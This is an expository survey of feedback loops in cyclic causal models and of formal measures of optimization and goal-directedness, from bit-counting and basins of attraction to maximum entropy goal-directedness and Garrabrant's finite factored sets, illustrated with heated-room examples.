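Stability implies that a solution exists, but the converse is false. Raise the gain of the correctly wired heater to 2, so that H = 2(20 − T). The only solution is T = 15 and H = 10. Now suppose the heater reads the temperature once per step, and the room starts at 16, just one degree too warm:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 16 | 13 | 19 | 7 | 31 |
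| H | 8 | 14 | 2 | 26 | −22 |

The error doubles and changes sign at every step. A negative output means cooling. The model is still uniquely solvable, with 15 as the solution. The digital thermostat described by Desai and colleagues has the same problem.

Suppose instead that the room warms gradually, with dT/dt = 5 + H − T, and the heater adjusts at once. Then

dT/dt = 5 + 2(20 − T) − T = −3(T − 15),

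and a room that starts at 16 approaches 15 smoothly. It even gets there faster than at the lower gain. The two processes have the same equations, the same graph and the same results under every intervention in the causal model. What separates them is how far the room moves before the heater looks again. If in each step the temperature covers only a fraction s of the distance to its new target, the error gets multiplied by 1 − 3s. It shrinks whenever s is below 2/3, and with s = 1/3 the room reaches 15 in a single step. A delay can also spoil the continuous version. If the heater acts on old readings, the room starts to swing once they are more than about 1.2 time units old.

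For linear models there is a general test. Write the equations as x = Bx + c, where the matrix B contains the coefficients and c everything else. There is exactly one solution if the determinant of I − B is not zero. Updating all variables together, over and over, reaches it from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of B is below 1. The spectral radius is the size of B's largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which repeated updating stretches an error. They can be complex numbers, in which case the error also rotates or changes sign. The table applies these conditions, and the one for continuous adjustment with both variables moving at the same speed, to the heater at gain 2 and to its miswired version:

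| Property | Condition on the eigenvalues of B | Correct wiring (±1.41i) | Reversed wiring (±1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one solution | none equals 1 | yes, T = 15 | yes, T = 35 |
| Repeated updating settles | all below 1 in size | no | no |
| Continuous adjustment settles | all have real part below 1 | yes | no |

In the last column, where the gain is 2, a heater wired to cool the room has an equilibrium at 35 degrees, with an output of −30. A room that starts at 5 degrees never reaches that equilibrium and instead keeps getting colder. Anyone who predicted the effect of the wiring by solving the equations would wrongly expect the room to warm to 35 degrees.

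The same conditions explain when one can understand a solution as influence travelling around a loop. If the weather adds one degree, the heater at gain 0.5 removes half a degree, then returns a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − … is 2/3, which is the room's actual response. At gain 2 the sum is 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + …, which has no limit, but the equations still give a response of 1/3. Spirtes noted in 1995 that economists used such equations for feedback in equilibrium, and that it was an open problem which causal processes would reach that equilibrium. Any definition of optimization that refers to where a system ends up requires knowing whether the system reaches equilibrium, and unique solvability doesn't guarantee that it does.

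### Settling first or intervening first

The computer scientist Denver Dash showed in 2005 that intervening on a stable process and then letting it settle can give a different result from letting it settle first, writing down a causal model of the equilibrium, and intervening on that model.

The heater with integral control illustrates this. Let its output change at the rate dH/dt = 20 − T, while T = 5 + H. Simon's causal ordering puts T before H here, so the equilibrium model is T = 20 and H = T − 5. The two procedures then give:

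| Intervention | Settle, then intervene | Intervene, then settle |
|---|---|---|
| H set to 8 | T = 20 | T = 13 |
| T set to 4 | H = −1 | H rises without limit |

The right-hand column shows what would happen in the room. In the left-hand column, the heater has no effect on the temperature, and a cold room makes the heater switch to cooling. Dash argued that the order on the right is correct for the usual meaning of manipulating a system, and warned that a causal graph learned from equilibrium data may describe the settled system well and still mispredict what an intervention would do. Data on players who have settled into an equilibrium of a game carry a related risk.

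This is consistent with the work of Mooij and colleagues, in which the two orders agree. Their equations keep the labels from the original process, so 20 − T = 0 remains the heater's equation, although it contains no H. Setting H to 8 removes that equation and gives T = 13. Setting T to 4 leaves the contradiction 20 − 4 = 0, which matches the heater's output never settling. Simon's ordering assigns the same equation to T instead, which causes the error. Integral control also fails the stability condition for Mooij and colleagues' full derivation, because the heater has no resting point when the temperature is clamped at 4. Bongers and colleagues can still represent integral control with their self-cycle.

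The failure is inconvenient for defining agency because it affects systems that seem to have goals. A heater with integral control brings the room to 20 degrees whatever the weather, so it looks the most goal-directed of the heaters here. It is also the one whose most natural equilibrium model gets the effects of interventions wrong.

### Conserved quantities

Mooij and colleagues left systems without a single equilibrium for later work. One example is the row of springs when it is not attached to walls, because its total momentum then depends on how it started.

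The same difficulty arises with two equal rooms that are joined by a door and sealed off from the outside. Heat flows from the warmer room to the cooler one until T₁ = T₂. The structural equations are then T₁ = T₂ and T₂ = T₁, the loop with many solutions from the start of this section. But the actual rooms settle at a single temperature. If they start at 10 and 20 degrees, they both end at 15, because the sum of the two temperatures stays at 30.

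Adding T₁ + T₂ = 30 as a third equation picks out the right solution, but that equation can fail under intervention. If someone uses a heater and a cooling unit to hold the first room at 12, the second also goes to 12, and the sum is 24. Tineke Blom, Bongers and Mooij proposed causal constraints models for such cases in 2019, in which every equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. Here T₁ + T₂ = 30 holds only when nobody intervenes, while T₂ = T₁ also holds when someone controls the first room. An ordinary SCM is the special case in which each variable's equation holds under every intervention that leaves that variable alone.

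The constant 30 comes from the starting temperatures, so the selection rule for this loop is its history. A timeless model can include that history only as a number that someone has to supply. Another drawback of the added flexibility, according to Bongers and colleagues, is that causal constraints models have no single graph from which one can read both independences and causal effects.

### Counterfactuals and changes to a rule

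The interventions discussed so far set a variable to a constant. Saha and colleagues study milder ones, called shift-scale interventions, which keep a variable's equation but multiply its right-hand side by a number a and add a number b. Setting a variable to a constant is the special case a = 0. They use these interventions for counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different.

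On a day when the weather made the room three degrees colder than usual, T = 5 + H − 3, and the heater at gain 0.5 gave T = 8 and H = 6. To find what the temperature would have been with the heater half as responsive, one first recovers the noise, −3, from the observed values. One then changes the heater's equation to H = 0.25(20 − T), keeps the noise, and solves again, which gives T = 5.6 and H = 3.6. If the heater had instead kept its gain and added 3 degrees to the output its rule prescribed, the result would have been T = 10 and H = 8. The output rises by only 2 because the rule prescribes less when the room is warmer.

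Formally, one solves two copies of the model with the same noise, one for the actual case and one for the hypothetical case, and each must have exactly one solution. Saha and colleagues guarantee this with a contraction condition: applying all the equations to any two assignments of values to the variables must reduce the distance between them to at most κ times the original, for some fixed κ below 1. They prove that every model with this property is simple, because applying the equations repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same solution, and the argument works for any subset of the variables.

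Every shift-scale intervention with a between −1 and 1 preserves the property. Two such interventions in a row are equivalent to a single one whose scale is the product of their scales. Outside that range, the property can fail. For example, multiplying the original heater's rule by −2 gives H = T − 20, which has no solution together with T = 5 + H.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The heater at gain 2 fails it and still has a unique solution for every intervention that sets variables to constants. Even the original heater fails it in its original units, because a one-degree change in H moves T by a full degree, so κ would have to be 1. Measuring the heater's output in units of 0.8 degrees changes the coefficients to 0.8 and 0.625 in magnitude, and the model passes. Only the units have changed, so failing the contraction test is weak evidence about whether counterfactuals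 exist.

Halving the heater's gain is an intervention on its rule rather than just its output, which brings the theory closer to questions about goals. But whoever intervenes chooses a and b, and the model still has no equation for how a designer or a learning process would have adapted the rule to reversed wiring.

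## Measures of optimization and goal-directedness, 2008 to 2025

A cyclic model can show where a system settles and what each intervention would change, but its equations don't identify any outcome as a goal. From 2008 onward, several researchers proposed ways to measure optimization or goal-directedness directly. Most of them had time-ordered systems in mind, but their proposals differ in how much they rely on that order.

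### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure an optimizer by how small a target it hits. The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimization. Add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and call the sum p. The optimization power, in bits, is

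log₂(1/p).

If 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good, the result is 10 bits. Each further bit halves the target.

This calculation does not refer to time, so it works for the heated room. If the baseline heater's output is equally likely to be any whole number of degrees from 0 to 31, and the room is at 5 without heating, the baseline temperatures run from 5 to 36. The calculation ranks them by closeness to 20. The heater at gain 0.5 brings the room to 10, and 21 of the 32 temperatures (10 to 30) are at least as close to 20, so it scores log₂(32/21), or about 0.6 bits. Integral control brings the room to exactly 20, which only one of the 32 temperatures matches, so it scores 5 bits. In a cyclic SCM, one gets the baseline by intervening on H and solving for T.

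The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a heater that is switched off, the room is always at 5 and never comes within 10 degrees of 20, so p is zero and both heaters score infinitely many bits. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what counts as a random try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline an explicit part of the set-up, as a distribution over outcomes if one doesn't act or takes some default action, but doesn't settle which baseline to use.

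A high score also doesn't show that an optimizer is present. The thin wall with the neighbour's warm flat behind it scores the same 0.6 bits as the heater. Yudkowsky discusses a coin that always comes up heads, where saying that the coin wants heads adds nothing. On this view, describing a system as an optimizer is justified when it improves predictions and no mechanical description does better. Typically, the system's interim steps are hard to predict but its final outcome is not. The justification therefore involves time, which the formula leaves out.

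One commenter on the post pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. Another objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, so a search that examines a million options gets the same score as one that examines ten if both find the same answer. Yudkowsky regarded effort as a separate matter, which seems fair for a measure of outcomes.

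### Basins and disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers the path as well as the result. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes both what is changing and what is changing it, so one doesn't have to find an agent first. A tree qualifies because it still grows to full size after losing a branch, although no part of it is "the optimizer". Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A capped water bottle doesn't either, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

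Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It repeatedly replaces its estimate x with

x − s · 4x(x² − 2),

where the step size s is 0.001. Starting from 1, the first update gives 1.004, and the estimates approach 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, which is too generous. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, from 0 it stops immediately, and from 100 the estimates grow without limit. The unbroken range of starting values that lead to 1.414 runs from just above 0 to about 15.9.

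The equilibrium condition alone, that an update leaves x unchanged, reduces to x(x² − 2) = 0, with solutions −1.414, 0 and 1.414. It doesn't show that estimates move away from 0 and toward the other two solutions, or where one basin ends and the next begins. It also doesn't include the step size s. With s = 0.2, an estimate slightly off 1.414 overshoots by more at each step, while with infinitely small steps, every positive number leads to 1.414. These systems are very different by Flint's definition, and the first is hardly an optimizing system, but they have the same equilibrium equation.

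An equilibrium model also omits how a system responds to temporary disturbances, such as someone opening a window for a minute and then shutting it. In an SCM, ending an intervention restores the original equations and their solution. If that solution is unique, the model implies that the room always recovers, which is false for the heater with gain 2 that reads the temperature once per step.

Cyclic causal models can still represent how a system responds to lasting changes. A heater stuck at an output of 15 keeps a room at 20 degrees when it would otherwise be at 5, as integral control does. If the weather becomes permanently three degrees colder, the room with the stuck heater settles at 17, while integral control brings it back to 20. The cyclic models of the two systems give exactly these results. To apply Flint's definition in full, the modeller would have to add an update rule, or at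 least a basin of attraction for each solution.

Even with trajectories, the definition is broad. A critical review published with the essay argues that the phrase about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point. Without that phrase, the definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from a research wiki, accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind. It also reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system has gained acceptance.

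By Flint's definition, the heater at gain 0.5 and the wall are both optimizing systems with a target of 10 degrees, although the heater's dial is set to 20. Flint's idea of retargetability separates them somewhat. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target and leaves it equally robust. Turning the dial from 20 to 23 makes the room settle at 11 degrees. Getting the same result with the wall requires warming the whole neighbouring flat by three degrees. A timeless model can represent both changes as interventions, but it needs a separate measure of how small each one is. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) doubt that retargetability can locate an agent's decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

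### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a statistical test. At each time step the system receives an input and produces an output. A device hypothesis maps the history directly to outputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for it, with some rate of error. Each family of hypotheses starts with probability 1/2, and Bayes' rule gives

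P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the average probability that the family's hypotheses assign to the observed outputs, weighted by their prior probabilities.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the cell ahead and their own last move, while the possible agents each wanted to reach one balloon. These are the results, as negative log-likelihoods, where lower means a better prediction:

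| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The first row favours a device by nearly 300 million to one, and the second favours an agent by more than 900 to one. When the triangle switched from one balloon to another partway, the agent description was favoured only if it allowed the goal to change. A thermostat is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

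Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. If a system makes only a single two-way choice, its behaviour is too short for any goal to compress. And because the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, it may count accidental optimality as agency, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The second objection is stronger for a long, arbitrary-looking table of responses that happens to serve some goal well than for the rock, whose device description, "stays where it is", is very short.

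The likelihoods require a time order, even though Bayes' rule does not, because they multiply the probability of each output given what came before. If input and output determine each other at the same instant, the probability of the output given the input no longer describes the system alone, since the observed input also depends on the output.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed Dennett's idea inside a causal model. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives the degree to which a utility function helps to predict a decision. They use a causal Bayesian network, an acyclic model that gives each variable's probability distribution for every combination of its direct causes. One picks out the decision variables D and a utility function U, then proceeds in three steps:

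1. For each level of expected utility that some policy attains, find the most random policy that attains it. These policies represent all degrees of competence at pursuing U, with no further assumptions.
2. Find the policy among them that best predicts the actual one.
3. Subtract the accuracy of predicting every option as equally likely.

In symbols, for an actual policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

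Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 1, Pa_D stands for the direct causes of D, and n_D is the number of options. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

Take one choice between an option with utility 1 and an option with utility 0. The policies from step 1 choose the first with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), where β is a rationality parameter: zero for random choice, and larger for more reliable pursuit of utility. If the system picks the first option 90% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 9, and the score is

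0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 = 0.368 nats.

| Chance of choosing utility 1 | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.693 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.368 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | minus infinite | 0.693 |

The value in the last row is intentional, because a system that reliably gets the worst result is as predictable from U as one that gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score for such a system could be given a negative sign instead.

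In this example, a switch stuck on the first option also scores 0.693. Accidental success is less likely to score well in the paper's own example. A mouse observes whether cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time, for a score of 0.19. A mouse that always went left would find the cheese half the time and score zero. Variation in what the system observes can therefore expose some accidental successes, but only if it occurs in the situations used for the measurement.

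Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The score lies between zero and the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, and it is zero if the decisions cannot affect U. If the utility function is unknown, one takes the highest score over a class of candidates, such as all functions of some target variable. For the variable "gets the cheese or doesn't", there are effectively only three candidates: one that is higher with the cheese, one that is higher without it, and one that is the same either way.

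A system can make many decisions in sequence, so MacDermott and colleagues also provide algorithms. Starting at the last decision and working backward, the first algorithm computes how valuable each action is for a given β, allowing for imperfect later choices. It then adjusts β in proportion to

actual expected utility − expected utility of the model policy.

In the 90% example, this difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when β is zero, so β rises until the model policy also reaches 0.9. This procedure finds the best value because accuracy is a concave function of β. When the utility function is unknown, a second algorithm adjusts β and the parameters of a utility function, such as a neural network, at the same time. This algorithm can get stuck at a poor fit, so it guarantees only a lower bound.

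Both algorithms were tested in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. When the agent replaced its best action with another one 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best reward function the second algorithm found. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The scores for the environment's reward are probably low because a few slips at the cliff lose so much reward that the policy's total resembles that of a far more random policy.

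In a second experiment, the agent acted optimally while the goal region grew from one to four squares:

| Squares in goal region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, actual reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| MEG, unknown utility | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

Easier goals mostly gave lower scores for the actual reward, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. The other score stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, which fits a narrower and harder goal.

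MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the target, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. The measure also covers only the situations where the system was observed, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves take them to different parts of an environment.

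Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure intended to be easier to compute than earlier ones. It compares the probability of a policy under two ways of generating policies, such as optimizing a randomly chosen reward function and choosing actions at random. A classifier estimates the ratio of the two probabilities. In small decision problems, the classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on either one token per text or every token. A classifier could distinguish the copies by their internal activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the training signal detectably affects the model's activations, but not that either copy has a goal.

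### Goal-directedness inside a loop

MEG doesn't require a clock in principle, since one decision in an acyclic graph is enough. It does require that the decision not affect what the system observes when making it. Several steps in the theory depend on this:

| Part of MEG | What an acyclic graph provides | Possible replacement in a cyclic model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of a policy | One joint distribution, the product of each variable's distribution given its causes | The distribution of the solution, if each policy gives exactly one |
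| Description of a policy | Probabilities of actions given observations | The response function, including how noise enters it |
| Results about influence and intermediate goals | Independence by d-separation | Sigma-separation, with new proofs |
| Computation | A last decision from which to work backward | Equations for all the values at once, which may have no solution or several |

A serious problem with the second row is that some policies have no definite expected utility. Suppose a heater is either on or off, and the room is cold exactly when the heater is off. The rule "on when cold, off when warm", which a designer would naturally choose, then has no solution, while "off when cold, on when warm" has two.

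In a cyclic model, even random behaviour is not a safe baseline. Suppose one device tosses a coin and turns on for heads, regardless of the room's temperature, while another uses the coin to choose between the two rules just described. If someone holds the room cold or warm, each device is on half the time, so both have the same probabilities of action given observation. When the device is connected to the room, the system always has exactly one solution with the first device and never has exactly one with the second. MEG describes a policy only by those probabilities, which do not determine how many solutions a cyclic model has.

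Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, encounter a similar obstacle with two mice that choose directions simultaneously while observing each other's choices. The product formula fails, and they turn to game theory, where the number of possible strategies grows exponentially. They conclude that mutual influence makes the measurement intractable. The difficulty is real for large discrete problems, but the general claim is too strong, because the simple cyclic models of Bongers and colleagues have a definite solution under every intervention, and linear ones are easy to solve.

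One workaround uses existing theory by treating the choice of a rule as the decision and replacing the loop with its solution. Suppose a designer can set the heater's gain to 0, 0.5 or 2, and utility is minus the distance from 20 degrees. The graph then runs from gain to temperature to utility without a cycle. The solutions are 5, 10 and 15 degrees, with utilities of −15, −10 and −5. A designer who always picks a gain of 2 scores ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

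This measures the designer, not the heater, and it has the same weakness as equilibrium models. With reversed wiring at gain 2, it would use the 35-degree equilibrium, which the room never reaches. That equilibrium is as far from 20 degrees as the unheated room is, so the heater would score the same as no heater.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these measures require someone to choose a baseline, a set of hypotheses or a list of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency and claim that each depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments that the observer brings:

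- **A boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a causal model attributes an action to a system depends on which variables it includes.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if only a change of rule does.

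The heated room is an example of the second condition, since eliminating T and H leaves a model with no thermostat in it.

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They doubt that behaviour can, in general, show whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every policy is then optimal, so one can't tell whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole. If all the policies have the same utility, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) would be zero for each of them. A system with a goal can therefore score zero because its choices don't affect the outcome.

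One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Velocity depends on the frame, but physics has exact rules for converting it between frames. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of their frames nor a proof of their claim. MacDermott and colleagues have at least one result that connects two choices of target. If intermediate variables d-separate a system's decisions from a later target, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediates as toward the target. For example, if a system influences next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must be at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome.

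Frames have a more exact meaning in quantum theory. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) considers experiments in which the order of events is indefinite, and finds that moving to one agent's perspective may deprive another observer of agency. Few would apply this result to thermostats, but it shows that the dependence of agency on a frame can be stated mathematically.

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Hill and colleagues (2025) reject the premise that goals exist only in explanations, and treat goal-directedness as a phenomenon in its own right, separate from its usefulness to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard can accept the existing measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

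Interventions also rule out some of the competing descriptions. Abel and colleagues mention that behaviour without intervention does not determine a system's reward function. The broken thermostat and a working one set to 20 look the same until somebody turns the dial to 23, when only the room with the working thermostat gets warmer. An observer still has to decide whether to include the dial in the model, but that decision doesn't change what turning the dial does.

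## Finite factored sets, which derive time from structure

All the measures of goal-directedness described so far start from a list of variables, and the result can change with the list. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published a framework that needs only a set of possible worlds, with no clock or causal graph. Every way of sorting those worlds into groups counts as a variable, and the independences among the variables show which come before others.

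The motive came from decision theory. Garrabrant's *Saving Time* (MIRI, 2021) describes agency as a kind of time travel, because an agent picks an action for its consequences, so the future seems to affect the past. (Kenton and colleagues later turned a similar idea into an experimental test.) Garrabrant hopes that the loop disappears once one distinguishes the consequences from the agent's rough model of them. Causal graphs handle this distinction badly. If the rough version is a function of the detailed one, the natural arrow runs from detailed to rough, but the agent's model exists before the event. One can add a second copy of the rough version after the detailed one, but then nothing prevents the two copies from being swapped.

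### Worlds, partitions and histories

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) treats a variable as a partition, which puts each world in exactly one group according to the variable's value. Two variables that always carry the same information are therefore the same partition, even if they have different names.

A factorization of a set of worlds is a collection of partitions, called factors, that work like coordinates because choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one world. For example, the first digit and the second digit form a factorization of the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit and whether the digits match form another, since together they determine the second digit. A set of four worlds has four factorizations, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds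 together with one of its factorizations.

The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. In a finite set there is always a unique smallest one. Two definitions follow:

- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if h(Y) contains all of h(X), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains something more.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why this order can be called time. It treats the factors as independent sources of chance whose values become known one after another. If X is before Y, then whatever order the factors become known in, by the time Y can be worked out, X can be too. This gives a partial order, like Lamport's, but one based on what determines what rather than on messages.

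### Two bits and no clock

Let X and V be independent bits, and let Y = X xor V, which is 1 exactly when X and V differ. With X and V as the factors, h(X) = {X}, h(V) = {V} and h(Y) = {X, V}. So X and V are both strictly before Y.

That used a factorization chosen in advance. The more surprising result is that one can recover the order from data. Suppose someone records only X and Y, many times over:

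| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 12% | 28% |
| X = 1 | 42% | 18% |

X and Y are dependent, so a causal graph with just these two variables fits the table equally well with an arrow in either direction. But a third variable V, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 otherwise, is independent of X, because V is 1 in 70% of cases whatever X is. From this, Garrabrant argues as follows.

1. Since X and V are independent, assume they are orthogonal, so their histories have nothing in common.
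2. Y and V together determine X. Every factor in h(X) is therefore in h(Y) or h(V), and by step 1 it must be in h(Y).
3. By the same reasoning with X and V exchanged, every factor in h(V) is in h(Y).
4. V varies, so h(V) contains at least one factor, and that factor is not in h(X). Hence h(Y) contains all of h(X) and something more.

This holds in every factored set that fits the data, including those with unobserved factors. A longer example in the same paper derives a time order for three bits.

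The inference depends mainly on step 1. The same table would result if a machine drew Y first, with a 46% chance of 1, and then made X equal to 1 with probability 9/23 when Y is 1 and 7/9 when Y is 0. X would then come after Y, and would be independent of V only because those two probabilities happen to have the right values. The inference gives the wrong answer in that case. It is still reasonable in the way that causal inference from independences usually is, since it assumes that exact independence seldom arises by coincidence.

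Garrabrant also uses the idea to compare concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Grueness relates to colour and number as Y does to V and X, so it comes after both and is less basic. This partly answers the complaint that everything depends on the observer's choice of variables, since here the data give a reason to prefer some variables over others.

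### Orthogonality and probability

Garrabrant defines histories within an event E to handle conditional independence. The history of X given E is the smallest set of factors that determines X within E and whose values can still combine freely, within E, with those of the remaining factors. The second condition matters when E makes factors depend on each other. If E is the event that two coins match, learning the first coin also reveals the second, so the history of the first coin given E contains both coins. X and Y are orthogonal given a variable Z if, for each value of Z, their histories given that value share no factors.

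The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects this to probability. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The proof writes the probability of each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values and compares how the polynomials factorize. In the example, let p be the probability that X is 1 and q the probability that V is 1. Then

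P(X = 1 and Y = 1) = p(1 − q)
P(X = 1) · P(Y = 1) = p(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

If X varies, these are equal only when q is 1/2. X and Y are therefore not orthogonal, but they happen to be independent when V is a fair coin. Garrabrant and colleagues add that if an independence holds throughout any small region of the allowed distributions, it holds in all of them, so a coincidental independence disappears when one changes the probabilities slightly.

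They also show that the theorem generalizes the corresponding result for d-separation, and that factored sets can describe cases that causal graphs cannot. For example, let M be the average of several measurements, and let Z be M plus noise. M and the measurements each add no information about Z once the other is known. No causal graph has d-separations that match both of these independences and the dependence of Z on M and the measurements.

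They translate an acyclic causal graph into a factored set by using one factor for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes. Each factor gives the value the variable would take if its direct causes had those values. In the translated model, one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other in the graph.

### What happens to a feedback loop

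The translation computes variables in order, so it doesn't apply to cyclic models. But if a cyclic model has exactly one solution, one can solve it first and treat its independent outside causes as factors. Let the unheated room be at 5 or 8 degrees, depending on the weather, and let the dial stand at 20 or 23:

| Weather | Dial | Gain 0.5: T | Gain 0.5: H | Integral control: T | Integral control: H |
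|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 23 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 18 |
| 8 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 8 | 23 | 13 | 5 | 23 | 15 |

At gain 0.5, temperature and heat both have the history {weather, dial}, so each is before the other but neither is strictly before, which makes them simultaneous. With integral control, temperature has the history {dial} and heat has the history {weather, dial}, so temperature comes strictly before the heat that produces it, as in Simon's causal ordering. Both orderings describe the system only after it has settled. A loop with no solution, or with several, doesn't give a function of the factors.

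### Which changes are well defined

In a factored set, one makes a hypothetical change by giving some factors new values and leaving the others alone. This always works for factors, but not for every variable. In the room with integral control, for example, the heater puts out 18 degrees when the weather is 5 and the dial is at 23. If the output had been 15, the temperature would have depended on which factor was changed. Turning the dial to 20 gives an output of 15 and a temperature of 20, while changing the weather to 8 gives the same output but leaves the temperature at 23.

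Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history. The dial is counterfactable, but the output is not. In a weaker sense, X is counterfactable relative to a variable of interest W if the factors in X's history are orthogonal to W given X. The output is counterfactable relative to the heating bill, which depends only on the output, but not relative to the temperature.

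This explains well why some what-if questions seem clear and others don't. It resembles Mooij's point that different manipulations can enforce the same value and have different effects. Overriding the heater by hand is a third way to get an output of 15, but the four worlds in the table don't include it. The drawback of the approach is that the modeller has to include a factor for the override from the start, whereas in an SCM one can replace any equation.

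Garrabrant later applied the idea to a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice as an intervention and evidential decision theory evaluates it as evidence, and the two disagree about Newcomb's problem. When every option is a counterfactable event, they recommend the same thing. Their disagreement is therefore about which more specific event to change when an option is described too vaguely.

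### Observing without a sequence of steps

In the standard agent loop, an observation is whatever arrives before the action. Garrabrant's definition has no "arrives". Let A be a variable whose values are the agent's options, E an event, and W a description of everything the agent cares about. Then A observes E with respect to W if

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E does not happen.

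Under these conditions the agent can safely choose as if E were true, because the choice has no influence on E and makes no difference to anything that matters if E is false. For example, let A be whether a person will take an umbrella if it rains, E the event of rain, and W whether the person gets wet. The person counts as observing the rain because the plan doesn't affect the weather, and on a dry day it doesn't affect W.

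In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Garrabrant takes from Gary Drescher, the person can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor has put a large sum into the big box only if it predicted that the person would leave the small box after seeing the big one full. Let A be what the person would do on seeing the big box full, and E the event that it is full. With a perfect predictor, E happens exactly when the person would leave the small box, so A and E have the same history and condition 1 fails. The person sees the money but doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's sense, and can't treat the contents as independent of the choice.

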